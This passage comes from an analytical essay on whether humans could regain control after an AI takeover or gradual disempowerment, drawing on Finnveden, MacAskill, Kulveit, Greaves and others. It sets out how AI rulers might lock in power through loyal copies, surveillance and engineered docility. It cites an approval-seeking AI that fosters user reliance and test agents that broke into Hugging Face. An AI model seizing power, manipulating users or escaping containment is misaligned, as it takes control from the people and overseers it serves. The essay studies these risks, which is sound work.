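The institution would also have to control people. In the extreme, it could assign each person an AI guard of at least human ability. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that, by a rough estimate, matched a human brain's. Watching eight billion people around the clock at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade in the past, and AGI might make the world much richer. Much less surveillance might also be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of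 mass destruction, setting up a rival power or escaping into space. The authors are most uncertain about computer security, because a single hack might do worldwide damage when power is so centralized.

Such an institution wouldn't necessarily disempower anyone, since it could make revolution impossible and still let people change its policies by voting. The argument is about how a regime might last, and people's influence under it would depend on the regime's goals.

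Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could be stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun changes, so a civilization would have to leave to last longer than that. It might also meet aliens powerful enough to overthrow it, though probably not for billions of years. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

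Whether a regime lasts for millions or billions of years matters for survivors. People could outlive one that lasted ten million years. But if it kept them on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable, they would die out under it, and their loss of influence would be permanent. The regime would end then too if it had stopped technological progress before it could build spaceships.

### Does power tend to become more secure?

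*AGI and Lock-in* argues that if society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will eventually enter one. A constant recovery rate makes recovery certain in the same way. Suppose that AI rulers haven't yet secured their power, and that each century humans have a 1% chance of recovering while the rulers have a 10% chance of making recovery impossible. The rulers would then succeed first in ten out of eleven cases. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a small recurring chance of recovery, because the chance might not recur for long enough.

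MacAskill describes how rulers might secure indefinite control in stages. A government that is very likely to stay in power for ten years could use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". At the start, the regime would need only enough technology to stay in power while it developed the rest of what permanent rule requires.

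However, being "very likely" to survive each stage isn't enough for permanence. Suppose the regime has a 5% chance of falling in each stage, however long the stage is. It then has a 36% chance of still being in power after 20 stages, or about ten million years, and a 15% chance after 37 stages, or more than a trillion years. Its chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero. If the chance of falling instead starts at 5% and halves with each stage, the regime has about a 90% chance of never falling. So the regime has to become more reliable at each stage, as well as plan further ahead.

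MacAskill also describes ways for power to last without force. Rulers who can design the next generation, whether digital or biological, could give it values that include loyalty to them, so a dictatorship wouldn't need to watch its subjects. People with such values might never try to regain control, even if they were able to.

Control could also last without a single regime holding all the power. If attacking a star system is much harder than defending one, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely. In Bales's example, AI systems take the galaxy and leave the Earth to people. Strong defenses would make both sides safe, so people could run their own planet without fear of conquest but would never gain influence over the rest of the galaxy. In the past, though, defenders' advantages have been temporary. Attackers found ways to overcome castles and trenches, and control would last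 indefinitely only if the defenders' advantage survived every later invention.

MacAskill thinks events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to shape the far future in lasting ways. But he expects most of this century's reduction in uncertainty about that future to come from causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. He has in mind human dictators, treaties and the settlement of space at least as much as AI systems that seize power.

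### Could a misaligned AI keep its own successors faithful?

The argument depends on being able to build AI agents that reliably share a goal. Finnveden and colleagues say that if people never learn to do this and keep building more capable AI, the result could be "permanent human disempowerment" by misaligned systems. But their argument would then lack this premise. The AI in charge would exist because people couldn't control what they built, and it may have the same trouble with the AI it builds. They don't discuss whether institutions would be stable after an AI takeover.

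elifland and niplav, in *Successor alignment*, give this difficulty its name: the successor alignment problem is the one that AI systems have to solve to build more capable systems aligned with themselves. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it would make many AI systems reluctant to improve themselves. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI with a copy of its own goal. If each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two are rivals for steel, and the stronger one has a reason to get rid of its maker. To avoid this, the first AI would have to make sure that both were working towards a single shared total. Even then, the stronger system might develop dangerous intermediate aims of its own.

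Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can solve it, since people have recognised it and haven't solved it. He predicts that roughly human-level AI systems would prefer to stop improving until they had solved it. Critics reply that an AI could run faster and on more processors without changing its goals much, and that developers will improve AI systems whether they want it or not. Only the first reply would still apply after a takeover, because developers would no longer be in charge.

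An AI that had taken power without solving the alignment problem could avoid it by governing with exact copies of itself, as long as its goal was about the world and not about the success of a particular copy. Error correction and resets would protect an accidental goal just as well as an intended one. Even if nobody could write the goal down, an early version of the AI could judge whether later versions had drifted from it. But an AI that refused to build anything more capable would give up the ever-widening lead that Bostrom expected it to have, and people would have more time to find its weaknesses.

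The AI could also use the time to solve the problem. It could experiment on copies of itself and, with no rival hurrying it, wait thousands of years before building a successor. This is a fairly strong reply to Salib's argument when it is used as an objection to permanence, since the AI wouldn't need a solution on the day it took over.

If a ruling AI rushed to build a successor and the successor overthrew it, humans wouldn't necessarily benefit, because the new ruler might have no more reason than the old one to give them a say. Disempowerment can last even if the rulers' goals change, as long as the new goals don't give people influence and the changes don't start a conflict that people could exploit. In this respect, permanent disempowerment requires less stability than Finnveden and colleagues try to establish.

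If the rulers' goals kept changing forever, even a small chance that each change would favour human influence would add up. But if their goals changed once every thousand years and one change in a million favoured human influence, people would wait a billion years on average, about as long as the Earth may stay habitable.

### Mistakes that every copy makes

A majority vote among copies catches an error only if most of the copies don't share it. Critics of *AGI and Lock-in* have imagined a civilization of AI systems that want as much happiness as possible. One of them finds an argument that a new kind of mind would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the systems share the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing, so every copy accepts it. They then fill the universe with something they never wanted, even though every stored copy of their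 goal is still perfect.

One reply is that the AIs could repeat the reasoning under many different conditions, or forbid nearly all of their number from doing anything resembling philosophy. That would reduce the risk, but new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it, so a ban might also stop a lot of engineering. It would also be hard to design a filter for bad arguments if the designers shared the flaw.

 

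A mistake like this could give human survivors a chance to regain control if it left the rulers weaker or divided. It could just as easily kill everyone if the rulers' new project required the Earth.

### Would a ruler have to change in order to survive?

In the online discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist doubts that anyone could oppress a reproducing species for tens of thousands of generations, because any heritable trait that helped people resist or get around the regime would spread. Human rulers would change too, because their descendants would inherit a different mixture of genes.

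The same writer argues that an AI ruler with fixed values and priorities would be brittle, and that its subjects would eventually stumble on tricks that work against it. If it adapted quickly enough to keep up with them, its goals would change too, so its rule wouldn't be permanent in its original form.

The dilemma assumes that an AI can't change its methods without changing its goals. But a chess program can respond to every new opening and still play to win. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about the part of their argument that says a general AI could keep its goals while changing its methods over millions of years, so the objection has some force. But human evolution is slow. An AI could redesign its defences many times in the roughly 2,500 years that a hundred human generations take. It might also control who has children, or engineer people to be docile.

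*Stable totalitarianism*, another overview of the subject, describes the path to such a regime as a series of unlikely steps, beginning with dominance over a substantial part of the world. An AI that had taken over would already have that dominance, so the unlikelihood of these steps is more a reason to doubt that a takeover will happen than to expect recovery from one.

The evolutionary psychologist also asks why the rulers would keep people at all. An AI that wanted labour could build machines that work better than people, just as people may stop raising animals once they can grow meat without them. People would then face extinction, or neglect if the AI didn't need their resources. A regime would oppress people for ever only if its goals gave it a reason to keep them.

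### Drift between the stars

Spreading into space protects a regime from anything that happens on one planet, but it makes supervision harder because messages take years to reach even a nearby star and tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a regime concerned only with survival could occupy a few neighbouring systems and stay in touch. If it spread further, each colony could carry a protected copy of the regime's goal and an agreed procedure for settling differences when colonies met again.

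Having many colonies makes the goal less likely to disappear everywhere but more likely to change somewhere. If each of a million colonies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of drifting in a given century, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The others could probably contain a single rebel, but it could stay independent if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. A rebel colony would help humans only if its new goals gave it a reason to and it could reach them.

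### Which ways back would be closed?

The argument relies on different assumptions to rule out different routes to recovery, and an AI that had taken power might satisfy only some of them.

| Route to recovery | What would close it | What this assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revolt | Surveillance and overwhelming force | The AI dominates militarily and has enough loyal agents |
| Help from a rival power | There are no rivals, or none can attack | One regime, or a lasting advantage for defenders |
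| Death of the ruler | Stored copies that don't age | The copies cooperate |
| Defection by soldiers or officials | AI systems do their work | Those systems keep sharing the regime's goal |
| Change in the ruler's goals | Resets, votes and supervision | The AI can align its successors, and its copies don't all share a serious flaw |
| A disaster that people survive and the AI doesn't | Copies and power supplies in many places | The AI no longer depends on human labour |

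The table omits a voluntary return of power because none of these mechanisms would prevent it. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution could pursue its values until something external stopped it, or until those values implied that it should stop. If an AI's goal left room for people to regain their influence, the same error correction and loyal copies would keep that possibility open for millions of years.

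## Could surviving humans regain control if no AI were superintelligent?

Suppose no AI ever becomes superintelligent. The best systems do almost any job about as well as a skilled professional, but faster and at lower cost. Companies run millions of copies, and no single system is in charge, but people still lose their influence over civilization. Bostrom's unbeatable ruler doesn't exist in this scenario. The lasting institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe could exist, since it needs only human-level AI, but someone would first have to gain uncontested military and economic dominance and make AI systems that reliably share their goals. If nobody has done that, what would stop people from taking back control?

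An AI can cause a catastrophe without being strong enough to rule the world. The researcher Kaj Sotala therefore uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lower bar than Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". An AI has a major strategic advantage if its technology and other advantages are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths. For example, an AI that never dominated the world might still destroy most of humanity in an attack that also destroyed the AI.

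The lower bar doesn't settle whether the harm would be permanent. In that example no AI is left to rule the survivors, so they have the same prospects as people after any other collapse. An AI that outlived its own attack might stay in power for ten years or ten million, and we can't tell which from the size of its initial advantage. The most developed explanation of why people would stay powerless under AIs no smarter than they are is that they would have nothing left to bargain with.

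### How people lose their bargaining power

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, protest or choose what to buy. The systems also serve people because they can't run without people, but AI could end that dependence.

Companies pay wages because they need workers. Workers spend them on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages become a smaller part of total income, and AI-run businesses do more of the spending that guides production. People may at first suffer only relative disempowerment, growing richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Absolute disempowerment comes later, if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to meet their basic needs.

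States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. Governments also have to worry that their soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Taxes on AI companies could replace income tax, and machines could replace the officials and soldiers, which would give governments less reason to look after their citizens. As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other natural resources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

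Culture has also depended on people, because they create, choose and pass on its ideas. Ideas that ruined their followers would tend to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and recommended most of what people read, ideas could spread widely without doing people any good.

Disempowerment could last because, unlike a bad law that voters can repeal, it takes away people's means of reversing it. People resist losing power by striking, refusing to pay taxes, deserting from the army or boycotting products. Each of these works by withholding something that somebody powerful needs. Once AI supplies the labour, revenue, soldiers and customers, withholding them no longer has any effect.

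Using one social system to repair another also gets harder. Wealth buys political influence and shapes what people read, so people who have lost their economic weight will struggle to get the state to restore it. This could happen even if AI systems do exactly what companies and government departments ask of them, while those organisations have less and less need to care about human beings.

### How much of this is an argument for permanence?

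Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position*, the conference version of their paper, of an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence and "the permanent disempowerment of humanity". The longer version has no section arguing for permanence as such, but two of its arguments come closest to doing so. First, AI-run surveillance and police could stop a revolt before it began, with no human soldiers to change sides. Second, because the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, people would have no unaffected part of society from which to repair the rest.

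These are good reasons to think that people who had lost their leverage would find it hard to get any back, but they don't show that an opportunity would never arise. Police machines need maintenance and somebody to give them orders, and those giving the orders may quarrel. Gains in influence can also reinforce each other, as losses do, so people who regained real influence over one large state could use it to regain influence over the economy.

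According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), one of the research priorities Kulveit and colleagues propose is to find the tipping points beyond which people's influence would be critically weak. They don't claim to know where the point of no return lies.

The loss of leverage is a reason to expect the recovery rate to fall. Whether it falls all the way to zero depends on whether people keep any other kind of leverage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts part of this question in mathematical form. An AI gains from trading with people only while it depends on them for something, so the gains go to zero as its dependence ends. Giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts might keep the peace for a while, because an AI that profits from trade has a reason to keep its side of a bargain. But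 this protects people only as long as

d + c > s,

where d is how much the AI depends on people, c is what a conflict would cost it, and s is the share of resources that people need.

Suppose, for illustration, that people need 2% of all resources. If the AI would lose 0.5% by doing without people and 1% in a fight with them, it gains by taking their share. If it would lose 5% in the fight, it doesn't gain, even if it no longer depends on people.

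People who aren't useful to AI systems can still have leverage to recover control if they are hard to fight. Saboteurs who know the power grid would have this kind of leverage, and so would a state with nuclear weapons. Kulveit and colleagues concentrate instead on the leverage people have when they are needed. A superintelligence might be able to win a conflict with almost no losses, but it's much less clear that ordinary AI systems could. The condition also covers only whether people keep what they need to live. To regain influence over civilization, they would need enough leverage to demand much more.

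### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people who see themselves losing jobs and autonomy to organise against AI and to clash with an "AI-loyalist" bloc whose livelihoods depend on it. The displaced workers would often be highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier machine-breakers. He also doubts that the loss would be "global and permanent", because Europe, China and the United States have different institutions and will probably develop differently.

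Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He concedes that the direct impact was often short-lived, and these workers failed when the economy still needed their labour. He also acknowledges that a government may strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently by suppressing an uprising, and that humanity could still lose control permanently.

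Differences between countries would also help people regain control after losing it. If one large region kept people in charge, it would preserve skills, factories and an army, and people elsewhere would have an ally. This help would disappear if AI-run economies outgrew or conquered that region, which is a serious risk if doing without AI puts a country at a disadvantage.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, offers a guess that such outcomes are a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It suggests that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI shared human aims, because people are often selfish and incompetent and the AI might give them more effective control over their situation. It also raises the question of whether people could deal with the problems as they emerged, which may be impossible in a takeover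 or coup.

People can only deal with problems they notice, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that small losses of control might go undetected until people had already given up their authority. It also says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Without one, researchers have no agreement on what to measure. A reader of the online summary by Kulveit and colleagues similarly asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

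Other critics reply that people could live on shares in AI companies, or on benefits funded by taxing those companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about the legal status and liability of AI agents, suggests that taxes might distort the behaviour of AIs less than that of people, since AIs may have no clear sense of leisure as an alternative to work. But shares and benefits are worth something only while a state enforces them, and the argument is about a state that no longer needs the people who hold them.

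### Turning the machines off

The most direct way to regain control would be to cut off the AIs' electricity or supply of chips. Advanced AI systems run in large data centres that are hard to hide, and their chips wear out or become obsolete within years. Only a few companies can make the best ones. If people still work in the power stations and chip factories, a general strike might be enough.

Even if no AI were superintelligent, people who depended on AI for food, water and medicine would face hardship if they tried to regain control. But this dependence is a weak barrier over the long run, because people might accept the hardship if their lives were bad enough, or prepare for it with farms and clinics that work without AI.

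People would find it much harder to regain control if robots ran and guarded the power stations, mines and factories, because they would have to win a war against forces that no longer needed humans. This would require a whole industrial economy to work without human labour. Such an economy would still have its own wars, accidents and shortages, and saboteurs would have plenty of targets along its long supply chains. If no AI is far cleverer than people, it's hard to see why the guards would catch every attempt for ever.

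### Divided rulers and friendly AIs

If many AI systems share power, some of them will probably compete, and a losing side might offer people influence in return for help. But people would need something to contribute, such as territory, factories or knowledge of the enemy's installations. Systems that needed nothing from people would fight without involving them, and people might still die in the fighting.

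The rulers could also agree never to arm humans. But a ruler facing defeat would have a strong reason to break that agreement, so humans would probably get occasional chances to regain control this way as long as the rulers stayed divided and people had something to offer. Those chances would end if one side won and absorbed the rest.

Some AI systems might want people to regain their influence, or might simply do what people tell them. If everyone had a capable and loyal AI representative, people might never lose much. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument doubt that this would be enough. One of them imagines monkeys whose valuable forest lies next to a city. Some humans sincerely advocate for the monkeys, but much of the city cares only about its own growth and security. The advocates earn less than humans who work for themselves, so they become a small and fairly powerless constituency.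 Eventually even monkeys with shares in the city's businesses have to sell the forest, and then they go broke paying rent.

The story shows how loyal representatives could lose influence without being overthrown. It assumes that they would fail to coordinate, but nobody knows whether coordination gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Loyal systems might also obey the law, in which case they would presumably refuse to advise their users on bringing down a government, even one that had stopped serving those users.

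Neither obstacle looks permanent while some friendly systems survive, since a small group of them can grow when circumstances change. Competition could still eliminate these systems if serving people cost more than it earned.

### Elections without power

On disempowerment, *How to Count AIs* says that humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". People could regain control by voting if officials and machines obeyed the results.

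A legal power can lose its effect, though. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which elections continue but representatives merely ratify AI recommendations they can't understand.

How firmly this would shut people out depends on what would happen if voters demanded a change. If officials merely didn't understand the systems, a determined government could train experts, insist on simpler systems and accept worse results for some years. If AI companies funded political campaigns and AI systems supplied the news, a majority for change might take generations to form, though opinion can move unexpectedly and those who shape it may disagree. Politics would offer no way back only if election results had no effect on the machines that enforce the law, or if elections stopped. People would then need a revolt, and its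 success would again depend on their remaining leverage.

### Relearning how to run things

People who regained authority would still need to know how to use it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) describes a "re-entry barrier" for people who have relied heavily on AI. They lose confidence in their own judgment, cope badly with uncertainty and, in advanced cases, can't do the work at all. The paper does not claim that this loss is permanent, but relearning takes time that someone taking over in an emergency would not have.

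*The enrichment paradox* (2026) reaches a gloomier result with a mathematical model. Once AI passes a critical level of capability, people can slide into depending on it completely, with almost no skill of their own. They then recover extremely slowly, because the model assumes that people learn in proportion to the skill they already have. The irreversibility therefore depends on that assumption, although the paper presents it as emerging from the mathematics. The paper also calls the dependent state only "near-absorbing", because a small term in the model, partly representing education, can still lift people out of it.

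Even slow learning can produce large gains in skill. As a simplified illustration, suppose that skill grows by 10% a year while it is low and levels off as it approaches its maximum. People would need about 22 years to get from a tenth of the maximum to half of it, 69 years from a thousandth, and 138 years from a millionth. Starting from a millionth instead of a thousandth only doubles the time. This assumes that people want to learn and have books or teachers, but even a much slower process would be short compared with the time a claim of permanence has to cover.

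Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one person who takes advice from an AI. The share of behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes from one round to the next according to

ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If the messages stop building reliance, η is zero and ε shrinks steadily. With δ at 10%, a person who followed the advice 80% of the time would follow it only 28% of the time after ten rounds.

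Reliance is therefore reversible in this model, but an AI rewarded for the user's approval will encourage reliance if it plans far enough ahead. In one example, doing so earns the AI more reward in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. Resetting the AI's memory often enough removes this incentive, but it doesn't restore what the person has already lost by following earlier advice. Oberman also leaves out the loss of skill through disuse, which would slow recovery.

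Lost skills are probably the easiest barrier to recovery to overcome, because people could relearn them unless AI systems also destroyed the books and forbade people to learn. *The enrichment paradox* suggests "fire drills", in which people regularly practise working without AI. But skills alone wouldn't give people control over machines that someone else is guarding.

### Handing power back

AI systems could also choose to return control. This may be more likely after a gradual loss of influence than after a hostile takeover, because many systems would still be following instructions people had given them.

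When no single system is in charge, competition is the main obstacle to regaining control. A company or agency that gave resources back to people would fall behind those that didn't, and none could hand back the whole of civilization alone, so they would have to agree to do it together. A lasting truce among the rulers would make that easier, but it would also end the conflicts that people might have used to regain control without the rulers' consent. Human-level AI doesn't guarantee that this competition would last forever. If it ended, the systems would still need a reason to give up power, and they might not have one for a very long time.

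### A threshold nobody has measured

Sahoo defines a "reversibility threshold" beyond which people can't rebuild their lost capacity "through normal institutional processes". Governments can still find the money and staff to retrain people before that point, but afterwards rebuilding would cost so much, compared with using AI, that no institution would have a reason to pay for it. The threshold would depend on how fast AI improves, how much people delegate to it and which institutions lose capacity.

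The proposal comes with a model but no measurements of the threshold. If C is the human capacity to challenge and change AI decisions, then each year

C_next = C × (1 − δD − α),

where D is the share of decisions that people delegate, δ is the loss from delegation, and α is a further loss that applies only when people don't use their capacity. Sahoo sets δ at 8% and α at 9%, based mostly on studies of outsourcing, institutional memory and skill loss. If people delegated everything and left their capacity idle, they would have about 6% of it after 15 years. The model reaches irreversibility after 15 to 20 years with these settings, after 8 to 12 with faster losses and after 40 to 50 with slower ones.

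In this equation, capacity can fall or stay level but never rise, whatever people do. The decline would be irreversible for any choice of numbers, so Sahoo's finding of irreversibility in all three cases isn't evidence that the result is robust. Sahoo leaves open where the threshold lies for real institutions, and the dates are outputs of the model.

The historical check is weak too. By Sahoo's classification, US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. But advanced AI played no part in most of that decline, and Congress could reverse it with a vote. (The paper also puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending in 2007, which can't be right for $150 billion out of a budget of more than $2.5 trillion.)

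Even an accurate measurement of the threshold wouldn't show that the loss of control was permanent, because people might regain control outside normal institutional processes, through war, revolution or a failure of the AI systems. Sahoo acknowledges that smooth equations can't represent institutions that collapse suddenly.

### Evidence from people who regained control

Many people have escaped rulers who once looked unbeatable, but in the best-known cases the rulers needed them. Britain governed India with Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. South Africa's mines and factories depended on the Black workers whom apartheid excluded from power. The enslaved people who won Haiti's independence had done nearly all the colony's work, and France's wars with Britain and Spain also helped them.

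Even a government with plenty of oil money can depend on its people. Iran under the shah was a rentier state, but strikes by oil workers in 1978 cut off much of its income, and the army declared itself neutral in February 1979. If machines had pumped the oil and served as the soldiers, neither the strikes nor the army's declaration could have happened.

The record is much worse where the rulers wanted land and could do the work themselves. Native nations in eastern North America had considerable leverage while Britain and France competed for their trade and military support, and lost most of it when that competition ended. In Australia and North America, indigenous peoples have since won back some land and legal rights, but not control of the countries that settlers built around them. They won much of this through courts and elections, where they could persuade other humans.

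An AI civilization that could do all its own work would resemble these settler societies more than it would resemble British India. That supports a low estimate of the recovery rate, but a few centuries of history are too little evidence to put it at zero. AI systems might also be easier or harder to persuade than settlers were.

People have also regained control of AI agents on a small scale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that the agents were its own and contained them.

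This shows little about recovery from a global loss of control. OpenAI owned the agents and could cut off their computing power, and nobody's food or electricity depended on them. Humans still ran the police, the courts and other companies. Disempowered humans would have none of these advantages and might face systems that would try to stay in control.

### Until stronger systems arrive

AI systems that had taken power might not stay at the human level. They would have a reason to build more capable systems to get ahead of their rivals, unless they feared losing control of those systems, as Salib predicts they would. If they succeeded, humans would face rulers much better able to stop them from regaining control.

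The outcome could depend on how soon stronger AI systems arrive. Suppose people have a 2% chance each year of regaining control from human-level systems. Their chance of regaining it before stronger systems arrive is 33% if those systems arrive after 20 years and 98% if they arrive after 200. Humans could therefore permanently lose control even if the first AI systems to gain it could not have kept it forever.

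To establish permanence, someone who argues this way must still show that people would probably fail to recover before stronger systems arrived, and that those systems would keep them out of power from then on. The second claim requires the stable goals or the lasting indifference to humans discussed earlier. The change of rulers could itself help people if the old systems fought the new ones or if the new ones happened to favour humans. If AI never got far beyond the human level, even a small yearly chance of recovery would add up over time, as long as that chance didn't fade and people didn't die out first.

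## Does disempowerment have to last for ever to be an existential catastrophe?

Suppose AI systems take over civilization, rule it badly for ten thousand years, and then lose power to the descendants of the people they took it from. By Bostrom's definition, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, because the loss was not permanent. If the descendants had never regained power, the same takeover would have been an existential catastrophe, and nobody alive when it happened could have known whether it was one.

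Greaves points out that someone speaking shortly after a seemingly permanent takeover would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but would have to allow for some chance, however small, that it wasn't. This is less awkward than it sounds, because an existential *risk* is only the chance of such a catastrophe. Before a takeover, people could still call it an existential risk if it had a 95% chance of being permanent. But once it had happened, they would remain unsure how to classify it for as long as it lasted.

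### Potential as a matter of degree

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start with a simple definition of existential catastrophe that counts only events after which we have no living descendants. This definition is easy to understand but gives the wrong answer in some cases. In their example, a totalitarian regime controls the Earth, prevents rebellion through mass surveillance and leaves no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. By the simple definition, the catastrophe was the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage was done when the regime took over, because after that it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone.

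Bostrom's definition puts the catastrophe at the right point in this story, since the takeover permanently destroyed humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the story so that the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons as before to prevent it. But it would be very odd to call it one if humanity does escape, since the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say the problem is that "potential isn't binary". The regime reduces humanity's potential without eliminating it.

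They therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. "Value" here means whatever we care about, and the probabilities are objective, so they may differ from what anybody believes.

If the last chance of escape disappears a thousand years after the takeover, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes. The takeover destroyed most of the expected value, and losing the chance of escape destroyed most of what was left. If people escape instead, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. The takeover is still an existential catastrophe, but the escape offsets the loss.

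Their slight chance of escape also makes it hard to use existential catastrophe as a dividing line. Stix and colleagues use it to separate strict loss of control, which is permanent, from events that are "ultimately reversible". While the regime lasts, nobody can tell which side of that line it falls on.

### What a chance of recovery is worth

Suppose that humanity's future was worth 100 units before an AI takeover, that life under the AI systems is worth nothing, and that recovery would restore the full 100 (ignoring, for now, the time spent waiting for it). If the chance of recovery is 10%, the future after the takeover is worth 0.10 × 100 = 10 units, so the takeover has removed 90% of the expected value. If the chance is 90%, the takeover has removed only 10%.

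By Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the takeover with a 10% chance of recovery is an existential catastrophe even if people later recover. The one with a 90% chance is not, and if people fail to recover from it, the existential catastrophe would be whatever later event ended their chances.

Recovery might also restore only part of what humanity lost, and life under AI might have some value. Let q be the chance that people ever recover, s the share of the original value that a recovered civilization could still achieve, and w the share that the future would have if they never recovered. The share lost is then

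1 − qs − (1 − q)w.

Suppose that recovery is 90% likely, but by then the AI systems will have used up most of the resources within reach, so that s is only 20%. If w is zero, the takeover loses 82% of the expected value. Now suppose instead that people will never recover, but the AI systems run civilization fairly well, so that w is 60%. This permanent disempowerment loses only 40% of the expected value.

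Whether these losses are large enough depends on the threshold. Greaves thinks either 50% or 90% would be reasonable, since the concept is vague anyway. Ord also deliberately leaves the threshold vague, in a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. He counts cases with "some remote chance of recovery" as existential catastrophes, provided that very little of humanity's potential remains. So even his definition in terms of destroyed potential doesn't require recovery to be impossible.

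A loss of 40% would be enormous on any of these scales, whether or not it counts as existential. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object to treating existential risk as the overwhelming priority because they think this assumes that most possible futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. If many futures lie in between, it could matter a great deal whether a recovered civilization achieves 30% or 70% of the original value.

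A threshold can also hide a gradual loss. If people hand over their institutions to AI in 45 steps, and each step reduces the expected value of the future by 5%, no single step is an existential catastrophe, but together they remove about 90% of that value. Someone who applies the expected-value definition to gradual disempowerment therefore has to treat the whole process as one event. That seems reasonable, and Convergence Analysis argues that existential catastrophes can be slow and need not look catastrophic while they are happening.

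The expected-value definition replaces the question of whether disempowerment would be permanent with the questions of how likely recovery is (q) and how much people would recover (s). This makes it easier to argue that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe. If the threshold is 50% and AI rule is worth nothing, it's enough to show that q × s is below one half. But showing this still requires evidence about recovery, as well as about who would win a conflict.

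The loss depends on the chance of *ever* recovering, q. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of recovery and a 3% chance of extinction per century, q is only a quarter, so the loss from the takeover is 75%.

### Greaves's options

Greaves considers four ways to define existential catastrophe: by extinction, by the value an event actually destroys, by the expected value it destroys, and by the potential it destroys.

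A definition based on extinction has to specify that the extinction is *premature*, because the universe will eventually be unable to support life. Greaves finds the concept of premature extinction useful but too narrow. It leaves out a permanent world dictatorship, for example, which worries people for much the same reasons as extinction does.

If what matters is the value actually lost, nobody can be sure at the time which events are existential catastrophes. The definition may also include too much. Suppose you help somebody across the road. This slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of the people born as a result sets up a permanent dictatorship. Your help then caused the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help a catastrophe, but she doesn't think this would lead anyone to make bad decisions,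 since not helping could just as easily have had the same effect.

Definitions based on expected value avoid this, but they require a choice of probabilities. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the available evidence supports each possibility. She tests them on a case in which a dictatorship uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, and only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it within their lifetimes. She asks whether their later discovery of the truth would itself be an existential catastrophe.

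Suppose people's evidence had made a permanent dictatorship 20% likely. After the discovery it is nearly certain, so the expected value of the future, given what people now know, has collapsed. But the discovery didn't make the dictatorship permanent. Greaves therefore suggests asking what *would* happen if people made such a discovery, without treating it as a sign of what the dictators had already done. The chance of a permanent dictatorship then stays at 20%, so the discovery is bad news but not itself a catastrophe. The catastrophe happened when the dictators made their rule permanent, whatever anyone believed.

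Greaves, like Carlsmith, doubts that potential should be measured by the best future that is still possible, since hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back where it was. She also describes a dictatorship that is very likely to last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The takeover hardly changes the best possible future, so on this reading it isn't an existential catastrophe, but she thinks it clearly should count as one.

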